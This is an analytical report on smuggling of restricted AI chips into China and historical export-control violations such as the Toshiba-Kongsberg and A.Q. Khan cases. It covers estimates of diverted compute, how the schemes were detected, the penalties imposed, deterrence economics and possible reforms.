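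Grunewald and Fist had two rough checks on the result. A Chinese start-up founder estimated in 2024 that the country had more than 100,000 H100s. Their own search of three Chinese marketplaces found 132 listings for restricted chips, and the sellers' claimed stock implied about 100,000 H100s. Neither check is strong, because the founder was guessing and several brokers may advertise the same chips.

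Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, estimates in *Diversion and resale* (2026) that 660,000 "H100-equivalents" were diverted in 2024 and 2025 combined, with a 90 percent range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. This unit converts each chip into the number of H100s with the same peak speed, so a B200 counts as about two and a half. The median estimate of the number of actual chips is about 466,000.

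Epoch combined two estimates of how many chips were diverted. It began the first with the total of alleged diversions, about 282,000 H100-equivalents. It reduced this total to allow for false allegations and chips that never arrived, then scaled it up to account for undetected smuggling, which gave about 530,000. It got the second estimate, about 700,000, by multiplying the number of dealers in China by the number of chips each might sell in a year and adding an allowance for buyers who don't use dealers.

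The biggest source of error is the share of smuggling that is detected. If investigators established that 100,000 smuggled chips had reached China, the true total would be 125,000 at a detection rate of 80 percent and a million at 10 percent. Epoch's middle value of about 25 percent draws on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, but chip smugglers may be easier or harder to catch than people who commit those crimes.

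Two cases, Supermicro and Megaspeed, also account for almost nine-tenths of the alleged computing power. For Supermicro, Epoch assumes that between half and all of the $2.5 billion worth of servers went to China, at least twice the amount that prosecutors have put a dollar value on. The indictment gives some support for this assumption, because it also alleges that "most" of the servers Company-1 ordered at the defendants' direction went to China.

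Epoch bases its Megaspeed estimate on press reports that the company imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors and that Nvidia found only about 86,000 of them at the company's sites. Epoch assumes that somewhere between none and all of the roughly 50,000 missing processors were smuggled. In April 2026, Epoch thought that Megaspeed and Company-1 were separate and had different suppliers. The December indictment alleges a link between Megaspeed and the Supermicro scheme, so Epoch may have counted some machines twice.

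Combining the two methods makes the result look more precise than it is. Epoch averaged the simulations draw by draw, which narrowed the range. It also raised the median, because both simulations have a long tail of very high outcomes. The narrower range would be justified if the two methods had independent errors, but both use several of the same cases.

A third estimate, from ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, puts the total at 452,000 H100-equivalents, with a range from 193,500 to about 1.3 million. The three studies agree fairly well, but they aren't independent, because ChinaTalk took its 2024 figure from CNAS and Epoch based much of its dealer model on the CNAS work. ChinaTalk's median for 2025 alone rose from 240,000 to 312,000 when the Supermicro charges became public, so one more large case could change these estimates substantially.

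Trade statistics provide a more independent check. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Smuggling would explain the gap, since an exporter has to hide the destination from Malaysian authorities but a Chinese importer has little reason to hide the origin. But countries often record the same trade differently, and not every server contains restricted chips.

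### Smuggled chips compared with China's other sources

ChinaTalk also estimated how much computing power China gets from other sources. The figures in the table are in H100-equivalents.

| Source | Median | 90 percent range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal purchases from foreign companies | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1,345,000 |
| Chips from Chinese companies | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1,100,000 |
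| Chips abroad that Chinese users reach remotely | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1,800,000 |

On these figures, smuggled chips supply about as much computing power as legal imports and half as much as domestic production. They make up a quarter of the computing power inside China, or about a third on Epoch's higher estimate. Grunewald and Fist estimated that smuggled chips made up perhaps 10 percent of the AI training capacity China acquired in 2024, with a range of 1 to 40 percent.

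Peak speed is an imperfect measure of how useful a chip is. Nvidia designed the H20 to comply with the export rules, and by peak speed it counts as only about 0.15 of an H100, yet ChinaTalk considers it arguably better than an H100 for running trained models. Chinese chips may fall short of their rated speed, and Epoch AI describes their software as bug-prone and poorly documented. Smuggled chips are usually among the fastest available, but Nvidia won't service them.

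China would also struggle to replace smuggled chips with its own. Epoch expects Huawei, the largest Chinese maker, to produce less than 4 percent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, puts Huawei's output at 1 to 2 percent of American production, according to the Hudson Institute.

None of these estimates traces smuggled chips to particular AI models. Grunewald and Fist note that of 22 notable models developed entirely in China by 2025, only two used Chinese chips for training. This is good evidence that Chinese developers relied on foreign chips, but not that they relied on smuggled ones, because they could legally buy fast Nvidia chips until October 2023 and the H20 until April 2025.

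### Does remote access make smuggling unimportant?

If ChinaTalk is right, Chinese users get more than twice as much computing power from data centres abroad, much of it legally, as they get from smuggled chips. Permitted sales could grow too. Chinese customers bought almost 1.5 million H20 chips before the United States restricted sales of them. ChinaTalk's total excludes pending orders for the faster H200, which BIS may now approve, and ChinaTalk thinks those orders could increase the total drastically. A government that wanted to limit China's overall computing power might therefore achieve more by tightening the rules on rental and sales than by catching smugglers.

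However, the comparison depends on ChinaTalk's figure for remote access, which ChinaTalk itself calls "the mother of all uncertainties". The large American cloud companies would not disclose how much of their computing power serves Chinese firms. ChinaTalk also suggests that long-distance delays make the overseas chips unsuitable for large training runs, but this objection seems weak, because the chips in a data centre need fast connections to one another much more than to users in China.

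Fortune (2025) cites a Wall Street Journal report that Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia in March 2025 with hard drives full of data, to build AI models on Nvidia chips there and take the models home. Malaysia's trade ministry said it was verifying the report.

A stronger reply is that renting a chip gives the user less control than owning one. A cloud company can refuse a customer or cut one off, and the US government can order it to, as the November 2026 rule on remote access does in some cases. A rule change can't shut off a smuggled server in China. A military laboratory has particular reason to own its machines, because a foreign cloud company might see what it was doing. For the users the controls are most meant to stop, smuggled chips could therefore matter more than their share of the total suggests.

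The sources of computing power also affect one another. After the United States restricted the H20 in April 2025, the Financial Times reported that smugglers brought more than $1 billion worth of AI chips into China by July. Some of that trade would have happened anyway, but losing a legal supply gave Chinese companies a new reason to buy smuggled chips. Tighter limits on remote access could have the same effect, so the current size of the smuggling trade is a poor guide to how large it would become if the legal routes closed.

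## How the schemes were discovered

In cases with a recorded first warning, the warning usually came from somebody close to the sale, such as a trading-company employee, a supplier or the seller's own compliance staff. The authorities then often took more than a year to act. Every estimate of how much chip smuggling occurs depends on a guess about the share that investigators detect.

### Kumagai's letter to CoCom

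In December 1985 Kumagai, who had been Wako Koeki's representative in Moscow, sent a detailed account of the Toshiba Machine sale to Ranieri Tallarigo, CoCom's chairman. Kumagai had watched workers at Yokohama load one of the machines onto a Soviet ship. A 1987 article in *Soviet Trade*, a folder of press clippings at the Ronald Reagan Presidential Library, reports these events and says that he had quarrelled with his employer, left his job and felt remorse about the deal.

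According to Wrubel, Japanese officials said that Kumagai had threatened to reveal the exports unless somebody paid him to keep quiet, and that he wrote to CoCom when no money came. Officials who had dismissed his letter had an obvious reason to discredit him, and his main claim was correct even if he did try blackmail.

CoCom had a staff of about a dozen and left enforcement to its members, so Tallarigo privately showed the letter to Japan's delegate. The Foreign Ministry passed the information to MITI, which had certified the machines as harmless. MITI interviewed the people involved ten times and could not break their story, according to Hamamoto (2026), *Japan Export Control Violation Cases*, an article that draws on parliamentary testimony and was written for a compliance-software company. The Tokyo District Court later found that everyone involved in the sale had agreed on the cover-up.

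In March 1986 MITI told other ministries that it had found "no clear grounds for suspecting illegal exports". Japan's delegate assured Tallarigo that the accusations were unfounded, and CoCom accepted the assurance.

MITI couldn't examine the machines because they were in Leningrad. But it also didn't bring in the police, who could have seized the company's files, and relied instead on the people with the most to lose from telling the truth. The police, in turn, relied on MITI to tell them whether sales broke Cocom rules. One police official told The Christian Science Monitor that when his agency had asked MITI about suspicious sales in the past, "they always said the thing was not against Cocom."

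### What reopened the case in 1987

According to the CIA officer's chronology in *The Toshiba Case*, the United States first obtained intelligence about the machine tools in early or mid-1986. Washington protested to Tokyo, which denied the allegations. A small Pentagon office, the Defense Technology Security Administration, had been following signs that the Soviet Union was trying to buy submarine technology around the world. According to the article in the Ronald Reagan Presidential Library folder, the detail in Kumagai's charges helped the office connect these signs.

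Japanese officials traced the discovery to the letter, while Pentagon officials described a series of clues. Both accounts may be right, and King's College London also says the sale may have come to light for more than one reason. The letter was specific but came from one aggrieved man, and the other intelligence gave American officials grounds to believe him. Some still needed persuading, including a senior Defense Department official who at first said that he knew Kongsberg and that it was clean.

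In December 1986 Fred Iklé, an under secretary of defense, took the evidence to Tokyo, where officials insisted they had already investigated thoroughly. On 28 January 1987 the Americans presented it at a CoCom meeting in Paris. Norway began a serious investigation within weeks. Japan denied the charges again on 2 March and complained to the US State Department about "threats" from the Pentagon office. The State Department pressed the office to back off.

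The Christian Science Monitor dates the decisive newspaper report, in The Washington Times, to 20 March. MITI opened a new inquiry at the end of that month. On 10 April Prime Minister Yasuhiro Nakasone, who was about to visit Washington, received a full briefing and ordered an immediate investigation. MITI filed a criminal complaint on 28 April, and two days later the police took away Toshiba Machine's files in trucks.

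MITI had known the substance of the accusation for well over a year by then. The main change was that believing the company had become more politically damaging.

The delay limited the charges prosecutors could bring. The nine-axis machines left Japan between December 1982 and June 1983, so the three-year limit on prosecuting the last of them ran out around June 1986. An effective inquiry that spring could still have led to charges over at least part of the main sale. For the later shipment of cutter heads from Yokohama, prosecutors indicted the company and its two employees on 15 June 1987, five days before the limit expired.

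### The Tinners and the BBC China

Suppliers and Urenco staff had suspected Khan since 1975, but informants and intelligence services uncovered his network's order for Libya. The CIA recruited Friedrich Tinner and his sons Urs and Marco, who were supplying the order. The date of their recruitment is unclear.

The best-documented date in the Tinner family's work with the CIA is 18 June 2003, when they signed a contract with Big Black River Technologies, a CIA front company. Albright and Rietz, who attended the family's trial in September 2012, report in *Closing the Tinners' Swiss Criminal Case* that Friedrich told the court he alone had made the first contact and had brought in his sons later. But according to a Swiss parliamentary report, summarised in Swissinfo's *Swiss man secretly helped CIA in nuclear sting*, six CIA agents won Marco's cooperation when they came to him on 21 June with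 what they called a search warrant. Both accounts could be true if the father had already agreed. Press reports, however, said Urs had worked for the CIA since about 2000 or 2001.

If the press reports are right, the CIA watched the network supply Libya for two or three years before stopping a shipment, but if the Tinners began cooperating in June 2003, the seizure came within four months. The Tinners had some reason to claim an earlier start, because a longer record of helping the CIA might have earned them more leniency. They mentioned no earlier work, which supports the June 2003 date. But the offences they admitted also ended that month, and both the family and the CIA had an interest in an account in which the crimes stopped when the cooperation began.

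Urs Tinner said on Swiss television in 2009 that he had warned the CIA about the delivery to Libya. The CIA has not commented. His claim has some independent support. The German magazine Focus had reported in 2005 that investigators found papers among his files that "only make sense if they were written for an intelligence service" (quoted by Arms Control Wonk, 2006). According to a press account carried by OODA Loop, the CIA had penetrated the SCOPE factory in Malaysia, where Urs worked, and satellites followed the cargo to Dubai.

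American and British intelligence learned in late September 2003 that a German-owned freighter, the BBC China, was carrying thousands of centrifuge parts to Libya. The German government and the shipping company helped divert it after it passed through the Suez Canal, and a US Navy ship escorted it to port, according to DW's *German Ship Seized with Uranium-Making Parts for Libya*. Officials boarded it at Taranto, in southern Italy, in early October. HeraldNet's *Parts interception may have forced Libya's hand* reports that the ship was less than two days from Libya and that its manifest did not list the parts.

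The judges at the Tinners' trial doubted how much the family had contributed. The three men refused to give details of their work for the CIA, and the court concluded that they had cooperated mainly for money and because they feared the consequences of refusing. They also seem to have chosen what to reveal. ISIS (2008) reports that they handed over centrifuge parts but apparently did not tell the CIA about the nuclear weapon designs they had. The Swiss government later destroyed most of the family's files, leaving less evidence to check either side's account.

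### Where the evidence in the chip cases came from

Prosecutors have described their evidence in the Supermicro case but not what prompted the investigation. The Justice Department cites encrypted messages, surveillance video from a warehouse and photographs of the dummy servers. It does not say how investigators got the messages, who supplied the video, or whether the BIS officer who visited in December 2025 already suspected fraud. Encryption protects a message on its way between phones, so investigators may have seized a phone or obtained the messages from a participant.

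The earliest publicly known warning came from Supermicro's compliance team, which allegedly held up shipments and began an audit in late 2024. Prosecutors have not said whether anyone on that team contacted the government. In the Zheng case, the seller was also the first to notice something odd, but it is unclear whether the seller reported it or investigators found the emails later. Public accounts of the Houston case describe the shipping papers, the payments and a detained shipment, but not what first alerted investigators.

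Journalists played a larger part in uncovering the Megaspeed affair, using serial numbers and trade records, and C4ADS found suspicious shipments in commercial shipping records. Investigators can use such records to identify a machine or a route without help from anyone in the scheme, but the records rarely show what the seller knew. Prosecutors have relied on messages and guilty pleas to establish that.

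### How long detection took

Times in the table run from the first known diversion or, if that date isn't public, from the start of the alleged scheme. A warning is the earliest sign known to have been recognised by someone outside the scheme.

| Case | Start | First known warning and who received it | Time to warning | First major enforcement step | Time from warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Khan in the Netherlands | September 1974, by his account | August 1975, Emerson Electric | 11 months | Dutch conviction in 1983, later overturned | About 8 years |
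| Toshiba Machine | December 1982 | December 1985, CoCom's chairman | 3 years | Police search, April 1987 | 16 months |
| Khan network's sales to Libya | 1997 | By June 2003, the CIA; possibly 2000 or 2001 | 3 to 6 years | Ship seized, October 2003 | 4 months, or up to 3 years |
| Cadence | 2015 | By September 2020, Cadence | About 5 years | Plea agreement, July 2025 | Nearly 5 years |
| Zheng, Kelly and English (alleged) | First order, October 2023 | Early 2024, the seller | A few months | Charges, March 2026 | About 2 years |
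| Supermicro (alleged) | October 2023 | Late 2024, its compliance team | About a year | Indictment, March 2026 | Over a year |
| Houston | October 2024 | Not public | – | Guilty pleas, October 2025 | – |
| Megaspeed (alleged) | Not public | By June 2025, Nvidia | – | US blacklisting, November 2026 | 17 months |

Some of these warnings may not have been the first. If a bank or an intelligence service noticed something earlier and kept quiet, the scheme ran for less time before the first warning than it appears, and enforcement took longer to follow.

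The BBC China seizure may have been quick partly because governments can divert a ship on intelligence alone, while a criminal charge needs evidence strong enough for court. The CIA officer who wrote about the Toshiba affair complained that policymakers often confused the two standards. One Defense Department official wanted the agency to brief only what it could prove in court. If the agency had followed that rule, American diplomats would have had much less to show Tokyo in 1986.

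### What BIS can find for itself

BIS has few resources to monitor exports worldwide. Its budget was $191 million in fiscal 2024, and Congress provided about $235 million for fiscal 2026, less than a tenth of what Supermicro's alleged front customer spent on servers in two years. In 2025 it had about a dozen export control officers abroad, and one of them covered all of Southeast Asia, through which many of the chips allegedly passed.

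BIS made roughly 1,500 end-use checks worldwide in fiscal 2023. For China and Hong Kong, it selected an average of about 128 shipments a year for verification between fiscal 2020 and 2024.

More inspections would not necessarily catch more insiders. Customs audits after export uncovered 59 percent of the violations that Japan's trade ministry dealt with in fiscal 2024, according to ministry figures cited by Hamamoto. But intentional violations made up only 2 percent of the causes, and most of the others were mistakes, such as failing to classify a product at all. Deliberate evasion may be rare in Japan, or audits may miss it, because an auditor compares a company's records with its declarations and a dishonest insider can make the two agree.

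### Paying people to report

People who work on a sale can know things that aren't in any record, so some American legislators want to pay them to come forward. The best-known proposal is the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which Senators Mike Rounds and Mark Warner introduced in April 2025. As introduced, the bill would give whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the fines resulting from their tips and protect employees from retaliation. If those percentages had applied to all of the $140 million that Cadence agreed to pay, an employee who exposed its sales could have received $14 million to $42 million.

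A reward of that size could make reporting more attractive to someone like Kumagai. If the Japanese officials' story is true, he asked the companies for money first because no one else was likely to pay him. Rewards might also persuade people with minor roles in a scheme to come forward, such as the workers who allegedly helped to set up the dummy servers. But a reward set as a share of the fine grows with the offence, so a witness might gain by waiting to report it.

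The main problem in 1985, however, was how officials handled the report, which money would not have solved. Kumagai described the sale in detail, but his letter ended up with a ministry that asked the accused company whether his account was true.

### Why the known cases can't show how often insiders succeed

The known cases can't show how common insider schemes are, because they leave out every scheme that investigators missed. Suppose investigators know of 50 schemes, 10 of which involved an insider. If they detected a quarter of each kind, there were really 40 schemes with insiders and 160 without. But if they detected only 5 percent of insider schemes and half of the others, there were 200 with insiders and 80 without.

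The aftermath of the Toshiba affair suggests that undetected schemes can be common. Of the 17 Kongsberg controllers that clearly broke CoCom's rules, 13 had nothing to do with Toshiba Machine and might never have been discovered if Kumagai had not spoken up. Time reported that the Japanese government was said to be investigating about 20 other firms. MITI set up a team to search old records, and two trading companies were soon charged over sales to China, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Special Japanese team probes illegal technology transfers*.

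These searches cannot show how common smuggling is overall, because investigators chose companies and trades they already suspected. BIS also picks its inspections by risk, which is sensible for catching smugglers but has the same limitation. Checking a random sample of shipments would give a better estimate, provided inspectors could tell real servers from replicas.

The known cases probably also make insiders look more careless than they usually are, because insiders who stayed on good terms with their colleagues and wrote nothing down would be much less likely to appear in court records. Kumagai fell out with his employer, English copied the wrong people into an email, and a camera allegedly filmed Sun using a hair dryer to change labels.

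## What the participants gained and how they were punished

The Tokyo judges accepted that the two Toshiba Machine employees they convicted had not sought personal profit. The company got the sale, and the employees kept their standing in it. Many insiders are in this position. A false declaration can bring an employer millions, while the employee who signs it gets a bonus or just keeps a job, and only the employee can go to prison. Brokers and other outsiders usually keep more of the money, so their reasons for taking the risk are easier to understand.

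### Sales, commissions and loyalty

The Toshiba Machine contract that was supposed to save Kongsberg's Data Division was fairly small. Wicken values the four orders at issue at 16 million kroner, about 7 percent of the division's 1982 sales of 232 million. The division was still unprofitable even though its sales had more than doubled since 1977, so one more contract was unlikely to rescue it. Its managers may have hoped for more Soviet business. Kongsberg closed the division in 1985, before the police investigation began.

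Kongsberg had a different motive for its earlier sale to the Volgodonsk factory. It agreed to the contract in 1975 or 1976, before CoCom's members had settled whether the rules covered computer-based controls. Wicken thinks it then delivered the banned equipment because it feared losing the whole order, which included 58 control systems.

Resentment of the controls made such decisions easier. A Norwegian computing magazine complained that American firms could sell almost freely to the Soviet Union while others had to slow their machines down to satisfy CoCom. Norway had not made it a crime to break CoCom's rules, and Wicken suggests that the salesmen may have taken this as permission to treat the rules less seriously. But Kongsberg's staff gave false information when they had a valuable order to win, so resentment looks more like a justification than the main motive.

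In the Supermicro case, the Justice Department alleges that the defendants acted "to drive sales and generate revenues". As a co-founder, Liaw could have benefited from a higher share price as well as from his pay. He also stood to lose if the price fell, and Gerut reports that the shares lost a third of their value the day after prosecutors announced the charges.

Middlemen such as Wako Koeki and Gerhard Wisser took part for the finder's fees. Khan apparently began out of loyalty to Pakistan, but his later sales to Libya were mostly private business.

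### What happened to Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg

On 22 March 1988 the Tokyo District Court fined Toshiba Machine 2 million yen, then about $15,700. The court sentenced Hayashi to ten months in prison and Tanimura to a year, but suspended both terms and put the men on probation for three years. The four nine-axis machines had sold for about 4,125 million yen, roughly 2,000 times the fine. Even the cutter heads at issue in the trial had cost 23 million yen to make.

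A Foreign Ministry official told the Los Angeles Times that the sentences seemed light because this was a first offence and the men had not acted for personal gain. Japanese law allowed much larger fines, up to three times the value of the illegal exports, according to the Office of Management and Budget's *Department of State Position Papers on Mandatory Trade Sanctions* (1987). The maximum would have been about 70 million yen for the cutter heads and software, and more than 12 billion yen for the machines if prosecutors had still been able to charge that sale.

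The people who had approved the sale were not among the defendants. Masanobu Hisano, who headed Toshiba Machine when it made the deal, had stepped down in June 1983. His successor resigned in May 1987, and the chairman and president of Toshiba Corporation resigned in July, although the corporation's investigators found that the parent company had known nothing about the sale. Wrubel explains that Japanese businesses regarded resignation as the highest form of apology.

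The Japanese government's trade penalties cost Toshiba Machine far more than the fine. The government barred the company from all business with 14 Soviet-bloc countries for a year. King's College London cites an estimate that the blocked trade was worth more than $100 million, or 12 percent of the company's exports. The company probably lost less than that, because the government later lifted the ban for China.

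The middlemen were not punished in proportion to what they had apparently known. Toshiba Corporation's investigators thought that C. Itoh was innocent and that Wako Koeki had known, yet C. Itoh was barred from exporting machine tools to communist countries for three months, while Wako Koeki received a letter of warning.

Norway closed Kongsberg's trading subsidiary and replaced the head of the parent company. According to Wrubel, Kongsberg also barred everyone who had worked on Eastern bloc sales from future employment, even those who had not taken part in the illegal ones. In June 1987 Norwegian officials said that they had charged only one of eight suspects and that a two-year time limit on export offences had just expired. By October police had charged two more people, perhaps with falsifying documents, which had a longer time limit. Wicken's study appeared in early 1988, too soon to record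 how those cases ended.

The Reagan administration opposed automatic sanctions against the two companies. In a statement held by the Reagan Library, it argued that the real problem was weak national export controls. Congress imposed sanctions anyway. The National Archives' *Executive Order 12661* (1988) sets out the result, which took effect on 28 December 1988:

- For three years, US government agencies could not buy from Toshiba Machine, Toshiba Corporation, Kongsberg Trading or Kongsberg Våpenfabrikk, with some exceptions.
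- For the same period, nobody could import products made by Toshiba Machine or Kongsberg Trading, again with exceptions.

Toshiba Corporation kept its American consumer business, worth billions of dollars a year, although some members of Congress had wanted to shut the company out of the market. The import ban on Kongsberg Trading probably had little effect, because Norway had announced the company's closure in April 1987.

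### What happened to Khan and his suppliers

Courts in four countries convicted members of Khan's network, but few of them went to prison after sentencing.

| Person | Outcome |
|---|---|
| A.Q. Khan | Four-year Dutch sentence in 1983, overturned in 1985; pardoned in Pakistan in 2004, then confined to his home until 2009 |
| Henk Slebos | Convicted in the Netherlands in 2005: a year in prison, eight months of it suspended, and a €100,000 fine; lost on appeal in 2009 |
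| Gerhard Wisser | Pleaded guilty in South Africa in 2007: 18 years, suspended, with three years of correctional supervision |
| Gotthard Lerch | Convicted in Germany in 2008: five and a half years |
| Urs Tinner | Swiss plea bargain in 2012: 50 months |
| Marco Tinner | Swiss plea bargain in 2012: 41 months |
| Friedrich Tinner | Swiss plea bargain in 2012: 24 months, suspended |
| B.S.A. Tahir | No trial; Malaysia held him without charge from 2004 to 2008 |

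The participants' sentences are a poor indication of who suffered most. The Tinner brothers had already spent about as long in custody as their sentences required, so they served no more time. Tahir spent four years in detention without being convicted. Wisser admitted his part and received the longest sentence, but avoided prison.

Khan, who was at the centre of the network, received a pardon, and a scientist with similar standing at home might reasonably expect his government to protect him too.

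### Penalties in the computing cases

Cadence agreed to pay more than $140 million, about three times the value of its illegal sales. Prosecutors announced no charges against the few employees in China who were responsible.

Supermicro's penalties for its exports to Iran had been far smaller. In 2006 it paid $150,000 to the Justice Department, $125,400 to the Commerce Department and $179,327 to the Treasury, about $455,000 in total. Gerut quotes a sentencing memo that called the fines "sufficient to deter other companies from committing similar crimes". If the present charges are true, the fines did not deter people at Supermicro itself, though the two episodes are two decades apart and the company's business has changed.

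Most of the chip cases are too recent to have produced sentences. The Justice Department says Benlin Yuan faces up to 20 years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million if convicted, and Fanyue Gong faces up to 10 years. Judges usually impose much less than the maximum. Hsu was free on bond awaiting sentencing when the department announced the Houston case in December 2025. Sun is also awaiting sentencing.

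### When does evasion pay?

The economist Gary Becker proposed a simple way to think about such decisions in *Crime and Punishment* (1968). He treated offenders as people who weigh costs and benefits like anyone else. In the simplest version, a person offends when

gain > probability of punishment × size of punishment

Suppose a crime brings in $100 and the penalty is $500. If the chance of punishment is 10 percent, the expected penalty is $50, so the crime is profitable on average. At 30 percent, the expected penalty is $150, which is more than the crime brings in. The break-even probability is the gain divided by the penalty, here 20 percent.

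Toshiba Machine sold the four nine-axis machines for $17.4 million. Its profit isn't public, but at an assumed margin of 10 percent it would have been $1.74 million. The fine of $15,700 was less than 1 percent of that, so the sale would have been very profitable even for a company that was certain to be fined.

The export ban changes the result. If the $100 million in lost exports would also have earned 10 percent, the ban cost $10 million in profit, and the break-even probability is about 17 percent. Counting the second sale, of four smaller machines for $10.7 million, raises it to 28 percent. Toshiba Machine would have gone ahead if it thought its chance of being caught was lower than that, which seems quite likely given how little MITI checked.

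The maximum fine, three times the value of the nine-axis machines or about $52 million, would have been a much stronger deterrent. Assuming the same maximum applied in 1981, it would have made the sale unprofitable at any chance of punishment above roughly 3 percent. But the company only had to keep the sale secret for three years to escape the fine.

The calculation can give very different results for a broker and an employee, as the table shows for an imaginary sale of $10 million worth of servers to a hidden Chinese buyer. Every number in the table is assumed, including the money value of a year in prison.

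| | Broker | Manufacturer's employee |
|---|---|---|
| Gain | $2 million (20 percent markup) | $50,000 (0.5 percent bonus) |
| Four years in prison, at $500,000 a year | $2 million | $2 million |
| Fine | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| Confiscation of the gain | $2 million | $50,000 |
| Total penalty | $4.5 million | $2.55 million |
| Break-even probability | 44 percent | 2 percent |

Epoch AI's middle assumption was that investigators detect about a quarter of smuggling. At that rate, if every detected participant were convicted, the broker's expected penalty would be about $1.1 million, and the sale would still be profitable. The employee's expected penalty would be more than $600,000 for a $50,000 bonus, so the employee would be better off refusing.

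But the broker could secretly pay the employee to help. On these numbers, about $800,000 would make the risk worthwhile for the employee and leave the broker with more than $1 million. Controls that deter an ordinary salesman may fail once a buyer is willing to share the profit. The result depends heavily on the value placed on avoiding a year in prison, which many people would put far above $500,000.

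### What the calculation leaves out

Hayashi and Tanimura do not fit this model easily, because they risked prosecution for almost no personal gain. Hayashi disliked the plan but may have taken part to avoid the consequences of refusing his boss, such as losing a promotion or being seen as disloyal. Those consequences would have come quickly, whereas prosecution was remote. A heavier fine on the company might do more to prevent such decisions than a longer sentence for the employee, if it made the boss less likely to give the order.

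The loss of a career can in principle be included in the model as part of the punishment, but it varies greatly between people. An executive near retirement has less to lose than a younger engineer who needs another job in the industry. The judges noted that the two men had already suffered detention and suspension from their jobs. Supermicro put Liaw and Chang on leave the day it learned of the indictment, before any court had tested the evidence.

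The model also assumes that people admit to themselves what they are doing. Wisser took his job despite doubting the refinery story, and Green played down the military value of Kongsberg's equipment. Either man may have been making excuses afterwards. But if they believed even part of what they said, they would have underestimated the harm and the likely punishment, and a longer maximum sentence would have done little to deter them.

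A struggling business is also hard to deter. Kongsberg's Data Division was already at risk of closure when it broke the rules, so a penalty that might come years later can hardly have seemed important. By 1987 the division no longer existed, and the rest of the company bore the punishment.

### Why prosecutions stall

Some suspects, including Shuwei Sam Shao and, as of October 2026, Chang, remain beyond the reach of American prosecutors. The United States has no extradition treaty with China, so a buyer there may face almost no risk of imprisonment in the United States. Prosecutors are left with participants who live in countries willing to arrest them, often the seller's own staff and the brokers.

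A prosecutor who relies on a secret intelligence source may have to reveal it to the defence or drop the charge. In the Tinner case, the Swiss government destroyed most of the files, which helps to explain why the case ended in a plea bargain eight years after it began.

Proving intent is difficult because export offences often look like ordinary business. American prosecutors must show that a defendant broke the rules willfully, which broadly means knowing that the conduct was unlawful. Evidence of what an insider already knew can help prosecutors, as it did in the case against Hayashi and Tanimura. But many people at a large company handle a sale, and each can claim to have seen only a harmless part of it. BIS can impose civil penalties without proving willfulness, so settling with a company is easier than convicting the employee responsible.

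Cases can also fail for procedural reasons, as when Khan's Dutch conviction was overturned. The dispute over evidence stopped Lerch's first German trial, and he was convicted at a second trial two years later.

Time limits on prosecution gave Toshiba Machine a strong reason to keep lying, since its cover-up outlasted the limit for the main sale and came within days of outlasting the limit for the cutter heads. In response to the affair, Norway proposed raising its limit from two years to ten. Japan extended its limit from three years to five, which would have let prosecutors charge the whole sale.

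## Which reforms and technical checks reach a dishonest seller

Japan and Norway gave prosecutors more time after the Toshiba affair, but a longer time limit helps only once somebody has found the false declaration. Requiring another signed form does little against a seller who is willing to lie on it. To detect the lie, an official or compliance officer usually needs a fact that the seller did not supply, such as a catalogue price, a customs record from another country or a signal from a working chip.

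### Why three checks can be no better than one

Suppose smugglers divert 80 shipments, and each of three checks misses half the diversions it covers. If the checks are independent, so that passing one doesn't make a shipment more likely to pass the next, 40 shipments get past the first check, 20 past the second and 10, or one in eight, past all three.

Suppose all three checks rely on the same false inventory. A compliance officer reads it, an auditor picks samples from it, and a government inspector compares serial numbers with it. If it fools the compliance officer, it will probably fool the other two. The same 40 shipments then pass every check, so the three checks together miss half, as many as one would alone.

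Most real systems fall somewhere between these extremes. Let s be the share of diversions in which somebody has successfully falsified a record that every check relies on. If each of n checks independently misses a share m of the remaining diversions, the total share missed is

s + (1 − s) × mⁿ

Suppose the false record defeats every check that relies on it in 40 percent of diversions (s), and each check independently misses half of the rest (m). Three such checks then miss 47.5 percent of diversions, and ten still miss just over 40 percent. Adding a fourth check to the original three lowers the share missed to about 24 percent if the new check doesn't use the false record and independently misses half of all diversions.

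Adding independent checks also produces more false alarms. If each of three checks wrongly flags 5 percent of honest sales, together they flag about 14 percent. Among 10,000 sales that include 80 diversions, they would catch 70 of the diversions but also flag about 1,400 honest sales. An agency as small as BIS couldn't investigate them all, so a check's value depends on how rarely it flags honest sales as well as how many diversions it catches.

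### What Japan and Norway changed

In 1987 Japan mostly added staff and reviewers. Nomos reports that MITI's staff for export licensing and strategic trade grew from 40 to 103 within a year. A new council examined applications for the most sensitive goods and for goods worth more than 100 million yen, and the ministry added about ten outside technical specialists to the council. The Foreign Ministry gained a formal right to exchange views with MITI on strategic trade. Japan also made attempted illegal exports punishable.

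The licensing steps hardly changed, although officials reviewed applications more thoroughly. Exporters could still request a Certificate of Non-Conformity, apparently the document that let Toshiba Machine's disguised machines leave the country. Council review of these requests might have caught the machines, because each cost about ten times the council's threshold and a specialist might have wondered why a two-axis drilling machine was so expensive. A price is harder to falsify than a model name because the buyer has to pay it.

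One less prominent change allowed MITI's inspectors to ask for reports from people and companies other than the suspected manufacturer or exporter, starting in June 1987, according to the chronology in the Office of Management and Budget file. When MITI investigated Kumagai's letter earlier, it had relied on people who had agreed on a false story.

MITI also pressed exporters to set up internal compliance programmes. About 2,200 companies had done so by the time Nomos wrote, and the ministry had approved nearly 700. Such a programme can stop a salesman who acts alone, but it would have been much less useful at Toshiba Machine, where the executives approved the sale and could have overruled the compliance staff.

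Norway's proposals relied less on the exporter. They included random checks of companies' procedures and five to ten export-control experts for the customs service. A customs engineer who opened one of Kongsberg's controllers could have counted its axes, even if the controller was mislabeled. Norway also planned to make accomplices and negligent participants liable, which would give a dishonest seller's colleagues a reason to ask questions.

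### Resolution 1540 and Malaysia's trade law

On 28 April 2004, less than three months after Khan's televised confession, the UN Security Council adopted Resolution 1540. It requires every state to prohibit individuals and groups from acquiring nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and to control the export, transit and transshipment of related materials. Khan's network had deliberately placed workshops and shipping points in countries with weak export laws.

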